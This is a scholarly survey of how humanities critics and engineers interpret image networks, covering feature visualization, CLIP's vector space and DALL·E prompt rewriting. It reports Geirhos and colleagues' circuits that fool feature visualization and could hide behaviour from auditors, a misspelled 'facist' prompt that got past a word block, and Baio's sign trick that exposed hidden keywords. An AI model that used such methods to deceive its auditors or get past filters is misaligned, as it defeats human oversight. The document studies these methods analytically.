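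Offert and Bell distinguish two forms of bias in image networks, syntactic and semantic. Syntactic bias concerns visual patterns. Common CNNs, for example, respond more to texture than to shape. Without regularization, this bias leads to pictures that look like noise. Semantic bias concerns objects. People think of an object as one thing in one place, but a CNN spreads an object's aspects over many entangled units. Researchers can counter both biases with constraints, but Offert and Bell argue that each constraint also moves the picture further from the network's own perceptual topology. They therefore consider a recognisable picture less faithful to the network than one that shows only noise.

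Fabian Offert and Peter Bell conclude that feature visualizations are closer to illustrations of machine vision than to traces of it, in the way that a photograph is a trace of a scene. They call them "technical metapictures". The image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell used "metapicture" for pictures about pictures, which make viewers think about what it is to depict and to see. A painting of a painter at work could be one. Feature visualizations seem to offer a similar way to think about machine vision, but they need to be interpreted twice, first by the engineers who choose the constraints and then by the viewer. A critic who accepts this account has to study those constraints along with the picture.

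*Towards Open Computer Vision Methods* (2020), a digital humanities conference paper, also attributes opacity as much to differences between human and machine perception as to the size of models. This adds to Burrell's account, which traced the difficulty of understanding the digit network to the scale and form of learned models. If the 2020 paper is right, a network small enough to inspect could still be hard to understand.

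### Fences, sunglasses and Google

Offert and Bell also used the pictures to look for dataset bias. They generated pictures for the output units of several classes in InceptionV3, a CNN trained on the common 1,000-class subset of ImageNet. They regularized these pictures too, by shifting the image at random and applying a smoothing filter every 20 rounds. They then hand-picked some that showed unexpected properties of the data and compared them with the training photographs.

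The picture for "fence" had a fence's regular geometry, but also seemed to show people confined behind the fence. Offert and Bell found a few such scenes among the 1,300 training photographs for this class. They infer that the network will treat an image as more fence-like if it shows people behind a fence. They attribute the association to the habits of stock photographers and hobbyists, whose work ImageNet's makers collected from the internet.

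Offert and Bell then gave one of these photographs to Google's reverse image search. The person in it was more prominent than the fence, but Google returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing. They say a connection between ImageNet and Google's algorithm is likely but cannot be verified.

The picture for "sunglasses" mixed the glasses with parts of bodies and what looked like reflected desert landscapes. The training images for this class included many close-ups in which the lenses reflect the surroundings or the photographer. But Offert and Bell had mistakenly read the deserts into the picture.

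The photographs confirm that the training data contain both motifs, which is the best-supported result of the case study. The effect on classification is less certain. Covering the people in a set of fence photographs and measuring how far the score for "fence" falls would test it directly. The link to Google is weaker still, because a search engine trained on different data might also have recognised a chain-link fence. Comparing many photographs from ImageNet with similar ones from elsewhere would provide better evidence than a single search. Because Offert and Bell picked the pictures by hand, the study can't show how often the method finds anything of interest.

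### Interpretability in art history and image studies

Offert (2018), in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art*, argues that interpretability is desirable, "if not indispensable", even for a program that sorts paintings, where the need is less obvious than for a credit model. An art historian who relies on a classifier's results also relies on whatever it has learned from the collection. Offert proposes adding feature visualizations to the material under study and interpreting them alongside the paintings. He finds the visualizations' strangeness useful because it invites the kind of attention that art historians already give to ambiguous images.

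As a small demonstration, he took an InceptionV3 network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on paintings from the Web Gallery of Art, using 1,400 each of portraits, landscapes and still lifes. It classified 95 per cent of the validation images correctly. The picture for "portrait" seemed to show faces and, to his surprise, drapery. The highest-scoring training image was Moretto da Brescia's *Christ with an Angel* (1550), which contains two faces and three prominent pieces of drapery. The picture for "landscape" seemed to show the blue tint that painters give to distant scenery.

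Offert takes the painting as confirmation and suspects a historical or geographical bias in the collection. One painting is weak evidence, since a high score could come from the faces alone. But it is also an odd portrait, and the pictures can prompt a scholar to ask how a religious scene got into that class, even if they don't provide the answer.

Offert (2023), in *Maschineninterpretation mit Interpretationsmaschinen* ("Machine interpretation with interpretation machines"), extends the claim to explainable AI in general, at least where its explanations are images. He treats it as an imaging procedure, a term that in German also covers X-rays and other medical scans. Scholars of images can use such procedures to examine a model, but they must also ask how the procedures produce images, what the images show and how they show it. He insists that the two tasks belong together and that scholars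 can only do them with particular models.

He also gives a psychological reason for caution. Feature visualization depends on pareidolia, people's tendency to see patterns and faces where there is only a hint of them. The networks have different biases, and may classify an elephant with a cat's fur as a cat. He repeats the earlier paper's conclusion that the more legible these visualizations are, the less they reveal.

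### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

Engineers also had doubts, and some tested them in experiments. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one unit. These were either synthetic pictures made with Olah's method or photographs that strongly activated the unit. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs also strongly activated it. The two studies had 10 and 23 participants.

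*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) set people a harder task. The researchers took a photograph that activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. People had to say which copy activated the unit more. Defenders of synthetic pictures had claimed that these pictures isolate what causes the activation, whereas in photographs a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face. Someone who knows the cause should be able to tell which patch lowers the activation more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the task themselves.

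| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | about 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both tasks, so the synthetic pictures conveyed some information. Photographs helped more than the synthetic pictures in the choice between two images, and about as much in the task with patches. In the earlier experiments, experts on CNNs did no better than lay people. The results hardly changed when the researchers used units that Olah's group had chosen as particularly interpretable, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are clear because they were carefully selected.

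Borowski and colleagues designed their task to get the best possible performance, using photographs from the two ends of the activation range. Most everyday images fall in between, so performance on them would probably be lower than 82 per cent. Borowski and colleagues also cite Offert and Bell on constraints that make pictures look more natural, and ask whether natural images might be all that people need.

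### Can the pictures mislead?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first set out to deceive feature visualization by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. The circuit combines an existing feather unit, an existing donut unit and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualization. The classifier suppresses the donut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is synthetic. With a variant of this circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Another technique, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly the same visualization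 and left the accuracy unchanged.

A company could in principle hide a model's behaviour from a regulator in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues advise against feature visualization for outside audits. They grant that this may rarely be a realistic threat. They therefore next tested Inception-V1, a network that nobody had manipulated.

They reasoned that a good visualization of a cat should activate much the same units in the network as a photograph of a cat. They measured how similar the activations were at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the scores rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as similar to those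 for a real cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be.

The researchers accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but many of the low scores came from middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The experiment covers one network and one version of the method, so a better method might pass the test. The researchers stress that passing would not prove a method trustworthy.

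Their last argument is mathematical and applies to any method that only searches for the strongest activation. Suppose that a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and that a researcher has found one image that produces 0 and another that produces 1. A second unit could have the same two images and respond differently to everything else. A blurred photograph of a cat might score 0.9 with one unit and 0.1 with the other. Without further knowledge of the unit, the safest prediction for any new image is 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 0.5. This prediction doesn't use the pictures, and no way of reading them can guarantee a smaller error. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. Of the kinds they examined, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input were fully predictable.

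This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't contradict the 82 per cent. Actual units may be much more regular than the worst case, but a researcher can only find that out by testing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend the pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They also recommend viewing the pictures alongside photographs from the data set, but note that others have shown how to manipulate those too.

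### What the tests mean for the humanities argument

The work on Inception-V1 strongly supports Offert and Bell's view that feature visualizations are not traces of machine vision. Even visualizations that people can recognise are a poor record of how the network processes photographs.

These experiments do not establish that pictures become less faithful as they become more legible. An unregularized image of noise activates the unit strongly, but it is also very different from anything the network receives in normal use. The obvious test would be to compare a series of pictures of one unit made with gradually stronger constraints, and none of the experiments did this. If anything, the human studies suggest that faithfulness increases with legibility, because photographs are the most legible images and helped people at least as much as the synthetic pictures did. Offert and Bell could answer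 that they are interested in how a network represents the visual world, not in predicting its response to photographs. They would then need another measure of faithfulness, and they don't propose one.

Newer methods make the question more pressing, because their developers compete partly on legibility. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces EnergyDPS. In a small blinded study, human raters gave its pictures an average interpretability score of 2.92, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two other methods. Two AI models acting as raters also preferred it. In a separate comparison, on features found by sparse autoencoders, the researchers tuned the methods to reach similar activations before assessing the pictures. This is a sensible precaution against pictures that merely look good, but the misleading donut picture also produced a high activation.

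*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses photographs to test separately whether people can locate a feature and whether they can say what it is. In the location test, participants click on an image, and their score depends on how the feature's activation at that point compares with its average. A click where the activation equals the average scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If the average is 0.2, a click where the activation is 0.6 scores 0.75. In the meaning test, participants write a short description of the feature. The researchers check whether different people's descriptions agree, and use CLIP, a model that relates images to words, to measure how well each description fits the relevant parts of the photographs.

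Humanities scholars will recognise agreement between readers as a standard, and will also know that readers can agree and be wrong. Using CLIP as a judge adds a second network, which has its own perceptual biases and would need the same scrutiny as the network under study.

These tests hardly affect the idea of the technical metapicture, because it describes what kind of image a feature visualization is and how people should approach it, which accuracy scores don't measure. The finding about fences also holds, because its evidence is the training photographs. Offert and Bell used the generated picture only to decide where to look, which is the exploratory use that Geirhos and colleagues recommend. Offert and Bell's reading of the sunglasses shows why checking the photographs is necessary, since they would otherwise have reported a bias towards deserts.

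## CLIP and DALL·E: criticism of the vector space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and text in one vector space. The researchers who asked people to describe a network's features could therefore use it to judge the descriptions. Art historians soon began to search museum collections with CLIP, and engineers used it to steer image generators such as DALL·E 2. Offert and Bell had already argued that criticism of training photographs is incomplete, because networks also have a perceptual bias. Offert and other critics then extended this argument to CLIP's vector space, which they say has cultural and political effects of its own.

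### How CLIP compares an image with a caption

CLIP consists of two networks, one that computes embeddings for images and one that computes them for short texts. In a common version, each embedding is a list of 512 numbers. OpenAI trained the networks together on about 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them. Each training step takes a large batch of these pairs and moves every image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. CLIP can compare an image with any phrase a user types, whereas a classifier trained on ImageNet can only choose among categories fixed beforehand.

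The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

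Suppose that the space has only two dimensions and that a photograph of a dog on a beach is at (0.8, 0.6). The caption "a beach" is at (1, 0) and "a dog by the sea" is at (0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have a length of 1, so only the top of the fraction matters:

"a beach": (0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.80

"a dog by the sea": (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96

The second caption scores highest, but a reader can't tell why from the number 0.96, because the axes have no names and the score could depend on the subject, the style or even a word printed in the picture. To search a collection, the software embeds every image once, embeds the query and lists the images with the highest scores. It returns a list even when no image in the collection matches the query.

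DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released to selected users in April 2022, generates images from text. It embeds the prompt with CLIP, and another network estimates the embedding of a matching image. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise that engineers had added to images, then makes the picture. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the estimated image embedding to guide each step.

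### Semantic compression

In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) call the mapping of images to points in such a space "semantic compression". They explain it with a photograph of a tomato. A conventional compression program might give a shorter code to red, the most common colour in the file. CLIP reduces the photograph to 512 numbers, which have meaning only through their closeness to the embeddings of other images, including other tomatoes. The original photograph is lost, but a computer can use the numbers to compare it with every other picture and phrase.

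Offert and Phan think that a space like CLIP's contains "machinic concepts", formed from correlations between pictures and words. A machinic concept of a cat need not match the human one, but they don't consider it inferior or simpler, and they find it usually richer than any single picture a generator makes from it. They disagree with the idea, suggested by the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, that compression only takes things away.

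In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) searched the collection of the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York for "rhythm" using imgs.ai, a search engine based on CLIP. The results included sheet music, loudspeakers, album covers, abstract prints with regular patterns, and pictures that contained the letters of the word. An image generator would have been limited to one of these meanings.

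Offert and Phan also have a practical reason to shift attention from the data to the model. LAION-5B, a public data set for training models of this kind, contains five billion image-text pairs, too many for anyone to browse the way critics browsed ImageNet's folders. The best-known critique of a LAION data set relied on a search tool that ran on CLIP. Offert and Phan name LAION as the source of CLIP's training data, but only later, open copies of the model were trained on it. OpenAI has not published the original CLIP's training data, so critics cannot browse it at all.

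### The sign that gave the prompt away

DALL·E 2 soon drew criticism for the people it depicted. Offert and Phan cite researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University, who found that prompts such as "CEO" or "director" produced people who looked white and male 97 per cent of the time. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain the technique, and users could reasonably assume it had changed the model.

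On the same day, a Twitter user, Andy Baio, posted the results of an experiment. He gave DALL·E 2 prompts that ended with the words "a sign that spells". The model would treat any word that OpenAI's software secretly added to the end as the text for the sign. The people in the pictures held signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", and Baio concluded that adding words to prompts was OpenAI's whole technique. Offert and Phan repeated the experiment in October 2023 with prompts for a woman and a lawyer. The lawyer's sign had garbled letters that they read as "East Asia".

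By December 2023 OpenAI was rewriting prompts openly. ChatGPT passed prompts to DALL·E 3 after changing "a lawyer" to "a young East Asian male lawyer", for example, and displayed the new wording. It also replaced the unfinished sign with a blank white one, so Baio's trick no longer worked. When Google's Gemini models produced "racially diverse Nazis" in early 2024, many people called this an overcorrection. Offert and Phan call it an undercorrection, because the pictures show a past without the injustice that made a correction necessary.

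Offert and Phan infer from these events that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". The signs are strong evidence for this, since such words are unlikely to appear by chance, although OpenAI may also have made changes that left no trace. They also infer that companies now regard their models as complete representations of visual culture and find it easier to improve the users. The evidence for this is weaker, because adding a word to a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model, and a company that considered its model badly flawed might have done the same.

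Offert and Phan's main conclusion is that whiteness is so durable as a machinic concept that only a blunt intervention could interrupt it. They object to the word "bias" because it suggests a statistical error, whereas they think DALL·E 2 accurately reproduced the whiteness of Western visual culture, from museums to stock photography. The figure of 97 per cent is not enough to confirm this. If white men were also 97 per cent of the chief executives in the training images, the model reproduced its data, but if they were 80 per cent, the model exaggerated their share and something other than the data contributed. Offert and Phan could not check because OpenAI has not released the images.

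### What the past looks like to a search engine

In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, Offert (2023) asks whether CLIP and DALL·E 2 treat the past consistently, though he doesn't credit them with understanding it. He wants to know what the models add to a past that people already know only through photographs, paintings and other media. Since he could not inspect the training data, he used two indirect methods.

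First, he ran CLIP on a collection he knew, MoMA's, and searched it for "Las Meninas", Velázquez's 1656 painting, which hangs in Madrid. It shows the painter at work on a canvas that viewers see only from behind, and critics have long discussed it as a picture about pictures. An older network could have counted the people and found the dog. But CLIP returned, among other works, photographs by Joel Meyerowitz and Robert Doisneau that also play with who is looking at whom. Impett and Offert, who report the same search, also mention Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* (1973), which they think CLIP connected with Velázquez through its composition.

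Offert takes such results as a sign of "conceptual depth", but they may also result from memorization. Hamilton's print and Doisneau's photograph are well known, and copies of them may have been in the training data next to captions that mention Velázquez or the gaze. Unpublished photographs with a similar composition would make a better test, because they can't have been in CLIP's training data.

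Offert then searched for "images of the Holocaust". The results included US Army Signal Corps photographs documenting German atrocities, but also pictures with no historical connection to the Holocaust, such as a 1995 photograph of several pairs of shoes, one of volcanic lava and one from the set of a war film. Offert thinks that CLIP had picked up the visual language in which people remember the Holocaust, including its metaphors. He also noticed that every result was black and white, but how significant this is depends on how much of MoMA's photography is black and white.

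His second method was to generate pictures. OpenAI had blocked the word "fascist", so in October 2022 he left out the first "s" and asked DALL·E 2 for "a color photo of a facist parade, 1935". The picture showed a mass rally with red flags in the colours of early Kodachrome slides. A colour photograph from 1935 would have looked much like that, so the result alone proves little. Offert's stronger observation is that both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator, kept producing old photographic styles unless he added many specific keywords. He concludes that fascism is confined to a "black-and-white media prison" and that these models can't depict its return.

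Prompts for particular historical images failed in a different way. "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square, produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank. "Laocoön and His Sons, between 27 BC and 68 AD", which refers to an ancient sculpture of a father and sons killed by snakes, produced a serene Black family. Offert attributes the family's skin colour to OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias, so this picture is partly evidence about the hidden keywords. The soldier might be due to the training data, a filter or the diffusion model. The pictures show how DALL·E 2, as a product, depicted history in October 2022, but they are much harder to trace to CLIP's vector space.

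### Paris and the nude

Impett and Offert made their own measurements with CLIP and published the tools so that others could repeat them. For the first experiment, they collected 10,000 Google Street View images, spaced evenly across Paris, used CLIP to score each image's similarity to the text "a photo of Paris", and mapped the scores. The centre scored highest, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and the outskirts scored much lower. The places most similar to "a photo of Los Angeles" were on the periphery. The image that scored highest for "dystopian" showed the inside of a laser tag venue.

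All 10,000 images show Paris, so the differences can't reflect whether CLIP identified the city correctly. Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP represents Paris as a city of monuments and grand boulevards, a view shaped by tourism and national identity. This is plausible, and it also seems to be an effect of the training data, because people post more photographs of the Arc de Triomphe than of suburban car parks.

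The second experiment plotted 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity to "naked" and to "nude". Art historians have argued for decades about how the two words differ. Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a confident body, while John Berger thought a body becomes a nude when someone looks at it as an object. The images lay close to a diagonal line, so those that scored higher for "naked" mostly scored higher for "nude" too.

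Geometry explains much of this diagonal. Suppose that the embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.95. An image's scores are then related by

nude = (0.95 × naked) + (0.31 × r)

where r is the image's similarity to a direction at right angles to "naked". Unless r varies far more than the first score, the images will lie near a diagonal whether they come from Chicago or from a furniture catalogue. The line therefore reveals that CLIP places the two words close together, and hardly anything about the museum.

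Impett and Offert concentrate on the departures from the line, which are more informative. Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* (1874) scored as more nude than naked, and Hodler's *Day (Truth)* as more naked than nude. Classical sculptures of male bodies were on the naked side, although Clark counted some of the same types among the finest nudes in art. An Alfred Stieglitz photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso scored highest for both words. Impett and Offert infer that the nude in CLIP depends on gender and medium. Captions may also explain this, since painters and photographers often call a work "Nude", while the label on an ancient statue usually names a god or hero.

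They conclude that nobody can study images with CLIP without also studying CLIP. The warning is sound, but CLIP's scores alone don't let a scholar separate the two. A low score for a Paris street may reflect the street or the model. People who know the city could rate a sample of the same photographs, which would at least show where CLIP's scores differ from theirs. A second model, trained on different data, could show which differences are peculiar to CLIP.

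### *Vector Media*

Impett and Offert turned these ideas into a short book, *Vector Media* (2026). According to the publisher's description and the abstracts of their talks, *Vector Media* mainly argues that neural networks "dissolve" all media into a vector space where everything is commensurable, meaning that one can measure it on a common scale. People make and use photographs, poems and recordings in different ways, but the embeddings of these media differ only in position.

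Impett and Offert call the result "neural exchange value". In Marx's economics, a coat and a sack of grain have different uses, but both have a price on the market. Impett and Offert argue that a cultural object now similarly acquires value because it can function as a vector, regardless of its meaning or context. They conclude that bias lies in the logic of representation as well as in what a model represents. In an online talk, *Vector Media*, Offert (2026) added that a model's ideologies come from how it organises information internally, and are often not directly visible in its outputs or even in its training data.

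The book also has a historical side, which Impett and Offert (2025) presented in *Vector Media*, a talk in Venice. They traced embeddings through a series of attempts to compress visual knowledge, from nineteenth-century vector mathematics through the computational biology of the 1980s to models such as CLIP. They say that from the 1990s engineers thought of embeddings as a geometry that could produce knowledge as well as store it. Some computer scientists called this a post-structuralist turn, after the school of thought that looks for the meaning of a sign in its shifting relations to other signs.

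Their example is the best-known calculation with word embeddings. If "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2) and "king" at (3, 1), then king minus man plus woman is (3, 2), and the nearest word should be "queen". Engineers hoped that such arithmetic would reach meanings that no sentence in the training data stated. With real embeddings, however, the nearest word is often still "king", so engineers usually exclude the three input words from the answer. This rule is not part of the vector space, but it helps produce the famous result.

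Commensurability needs no further proof in CLIP's case, since OpenAI trained it to compare images and texts. The word "all" goes too far, because many networks handle only a single medium. It is also unclear how new the effect is, since library catalogues have long placed a painting, a novel and a song under one subject heading. CLIP, however, gives any two items a similarity score, and there is no librarian who could explain it. The theory's claim about value would be more convincing with a case in which embeddings determine what happens to a work. For example, researchers could examine whether curators who search their stored collections with CLIP exhibit fewer of the works that it ranks low.

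### Berry on ownership and rounding

David Berry, whose work on explainability dealt with people's right to an explanation, published two essays on vectors in 2026. *Vector Theory* starts from a similar idea, that meaning in these systems is a position. An embedding places "justice" near "fairness" and "law" and at some distance from "revenge", whereas a dictionary defines it by drawing a boundary around it. Berry warns that closeness should not be taken for truth, because words that merely occur together also end up near each other.

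Berry puts more weight than Impett and Offert do on who owns the space. Companies trained their models on other people's language, and now control both the geometry of the space and the price of using it. Berry builds on McKenzie Wark, who calls those who profit from controlling the flow of information the "vectoralist class". He thinks this class now also controls the space in which software computes meaning.

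Berry makes a more technical argument, about rounding, in *What is Vector Space?*. Mathematicians treat a vector's coordinates as infinitely precise, but a computer has to round them. The common training format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Engineers accept this because less precise numbers take up less memory, which leaves room for larger models. Berry argues that the rounding loses fine distinctions, such as that between "solidarity" and "compliance". When a model can't distinguish two such concepts, he writes, they drift towards the dominant usage, a tendency he calls "vector conformism".

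Rounding changes the scores only slightly in the example of the dog on the beach. In bfloat16, 0.8 becomes about 0.8008 and 0.6 becomes about 0.6016. The two captions now score 0.7995 and 0.9604 instead of 0.80 and 0.96, and their order stays the same. Rounding could reverse the order only if the two scores were already nearly equal. It also moves each number to the nearest available value regardless of what the word means or how common it is, so there is no reason to expect a drift towards the dominant usage.

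Berry acknowledges that the blurring comes mainly from the training data and a training goal that rewards prediction. He also mentions "suggestive evidence" that less precise models lose fine distinctions first, but cites no study. The claim would be easy to test. Researchers could store one trained model at several levels of precision and measure how well each version separates "solidarity" from "compliance", compared with pairs that start out equally close but have no political weight, such as "cup" and "mug". If the political pairs blurred faster, Berry would have a result that the training data alone could not explain, because every version would share the same data.

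### Does the pattern come from the space or from the data?

Offert and Phan take a similar step from mathematics to culture when they discuss the "curse of dimensionality". Under certain conditions, the distances from a point to its nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. They conclude that distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to become illegible, and they blame this when online shops recommend a second drill to someone who has just bought one.

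The mathematics is right for random points. Two random directions in 512 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, so hardly any pair stands out. But training makes the points non-random, and CLIP could not have found sheet music for "rhythm" if all distances in its space were much the same. The drill example has a simpler explanation. People who look at drills often look at more drills, and a program trained on their clicks may have no data showing that they need only one.

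Offert's essay on history ends with another geometric claim, that historical time has no gaps once a model encodes it as space. There is a point between any two points, and Berry relies on this when he imagines a "dat" halfway between a dog and a cat. Yet in his essay on precision, Berry describes the space as mostly empty, with meaning confined to a thin region that he calls the manifold. A model might therefore place 1935 and 1989 in separate clusters with nothing recognisable in between, even though the coordinates have no gaps. Researchers have to measure whether this happens. *A Matter of Time* (2025) examines how well CLIP and related models can estimate when an artefact first appeared, such as the release year of a car. Such measurements would also help to separate the age of the object from the look of the photograph, which the 1935 parade example mixes up.

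The space can nevertheless amplify an imbalance in the data. Suppose that a collection has 100 photographs of lawyers. Seventy show white lawyers and are at (1, 0), and the other thirty are at (0.6, 0.8). If training places the word "lawyer" at the average of all the photographs, (0.88, 0.24), its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the first group and 0.79 with the second. A search for "lawyer" ranks photographs by this similarity and lists all seventy photographs of white lawyers first, so a group that makes up 70 per cent of the collection fills 100 per cent of the first seventy results.

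This is the best support for Impett and Offert's claim about the logic of representation, because a critic who only counted the photographs would underestimate the effect. But the space enlarged an imbalance that was already in the data. With fifty photographs in each group, the word would be equally close to both, and the search would favour neither.

To separate the effects of data and design in a real model, researchers could train several versions on the same image-text pairs while varying the number of dimensions, the training rule or the type of network. They would also need to repeat the runs with different random starting weights to see how much the results vary by chance. If "lawyer" favoured white faces to the same degree in every version, the data would be the likely source, but if the preference grew or shrank with the design, the design would be responsible for the difference.

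The reverse experiment would keep the design and change the data, for instance by pairing "lawyer" with equal numbers of photographs from each group. If the model still associated "lawyer" with one group more than the others, that would suggest the vector space was the cause. However, other captions could also restore the association if words such as "judge" or "office" still occurred mostly with white faces. Researchers could avoid this problem by using artificial data in which they set every association themselves.

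Researchers can't run such experiments on OpenAI's CLIP because its training data are secret, but they can use the open versions trained on LAION. For an image generator, they would also have to test the embeddings separately from the diffusion model and use a version that doesn't rewrite prompts. In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E's pictures by adding hidden keywords to prompts, although by Offert and Phan's account it had altered neither the training data nor the vector space.

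Retraining a model can't supply the evidence needed for the historical part of *Vector Media*. A historian has to read engineers' papers from the 1990s to learn whether they expected embeddings to produce knowledge, and the papers of those who spoke of a post-structuralist turn to learn what they meant by it.

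## What a chatbot's answers can show about the model

Most people who write about ChatGPT have no access to its training data or parameters, but they can prompt it and interpret the reply, and much criticism begins this way. Offert and Dhaliwal call this practice "humanities red teaming" and consider it a weak method. In computer security, a red team attacks a system, usually with the owner's consent, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses it finds. AI companies also use red teams. A critic who searches for a prompt that produces an absurd answer does similar work, but then uses the answer to judge generative AI in general.

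Such verdicts can quickly become outdated. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, even when the prompt asked for "a perfect human hand with five fingers", and many critics made use of the mistake. One academic project applied it to the authenticity of war photographs, although a hand in a real war photograph may also have the wrong number of fingers. Newer models no longer make the mistake. A report that a certain model drew extra fingers in a certain month would still be accurate, but the conclusion that image generators can't represent the human body would need new evidence.

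Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit to what they call three "casuistries", in which critics apply a general theory to cases it doesn't fit. They name these after the benchmark, the black box and the stack, and include themselves in the criticism.

### One reply is one sample

The benchmark casuistry goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Critics often treat the game as a single decisive conversation, but Turing's prediction was statistical. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. One can check this by averaging many five-minute games. (Offert and Dhaliwal write that the computer should win with a likelihood of 70:30, which seems to reverse the odds,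 since Turing's machine only has to fool the interrogator 30 per cent of the time.)

Engineers' benchmarks work the same way. BIG-bench, for example, has over 200 tasks, and researchers run a task several times to see how often the model succeeds. Critics in the humanities, by contrast, tend to rely on a single observation, which Offert and Dhaliwal call an n=1 experiment. Offert and Dhaliwal conclude that critics of probabilistic systems need "a probabilistic form of critique".

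A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a chatbot summarises a short story and, in 20 per cent of runs, kills off a character who survives. The chance that ten runs in a row are correct is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so about one in nine people who try the prompt ten times will never see the mistake.

After a series of clean runs, one can ask how high the error rate might still be. If the rate is p, then n clean runs have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

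(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten clean runs are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 30 per cent (26 per cent without the approximation). With 100 clean runs the limit falls to 3 per cent, and with 300 to 1 per cent. These limits assume that the runs are independent, use the same prompt and settings, and that the company doesn't change the system in the meantime. They also apply only to the prompt tested, so a hundred correct summaries of one story are poor evidence about the next story.

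If someone has claimed that a system never fails, a single failure is more informative than a single success because it refutes the claim. But it hardly limits the error rate, since by the same reasoning as before, one failure in one run is compatible with any rate from 5 to 100 per cent. Published failures also seldom come from a single run. A critic who tries fifty prompts on a system that errs 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one error, and readers may see only that error.

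The failure doesn't show what caused it either. The chatbot might have confused the story with a film version in which the character dies. A critic could test this by asking for summaries of other stories, some with film versions and some without. If the chatbot got 18 out of 100 wrong for the filmed stories and 3 out of 100 for the others, this explanation would be much more plausible, though filmed stories may also differ from the rest in length or fame.

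The value of an output as evidence depends on how likely it would be under other explanations, as well as on the number of samples. Andy Baio needed only a few pictures of people holding signs to show that OpenAI was adding words to DALL·E 2 prompts. Suppose that "black" would appear on a sign in 30 per cent of pictures if OpenAI were adding words, and in one picture out of 10,000 otherwise. One such picture would then multiply the odds that OpenAI was adding words by 3,000. A wrong summary is much weaker evidence for any particular cause, because many faults could produce it.

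Offert and Dhaliwal ask only that critics remember that "even the best anecdote is a sample". They don't want humanists to copy engineers' benchmarks. They mock the experiments that "prove" machines can make art by asking people in a laboratory which of two images on an ordinary screen they prefer, without regard to where, when and for whom the images were made.

### Black boxes and stacks

Dobson objected to the term "black box" on historical grounds, whereas Offert and Dhaliwal are more concerned with how it affects critics' methods. The term came into the field from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A critic who accepts it will think they can work out how a system functions from its inputs and outputs alone. The result is often a "folk theory", which fits what users see but has little to do with the technology. The chat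 window encourages such theories because it shows only the conversation.

Offert and Dhaliwal add that the metaphor is good for business. IBM's web page on explainable AI describes models that not even their engineers can understand, and researchers in that field need opaque models to justify their tools. Critics who repeat the description help make the products seem more powerful than they are, a practice Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

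Offert and Dhaliwal see AI models as unusually historical objects. Engineers build each model from known parts, and sometimes put an entire older model inside a new one, as OpenAI did when it used CLIP in DALL·E 2. A critic can learn much of this history from published papers, though this works less well for the newest commercial chatbots, whose makers publish little about their design. Offert and Dhaliwal also concede that it is hard to tell what a network does from its weights.

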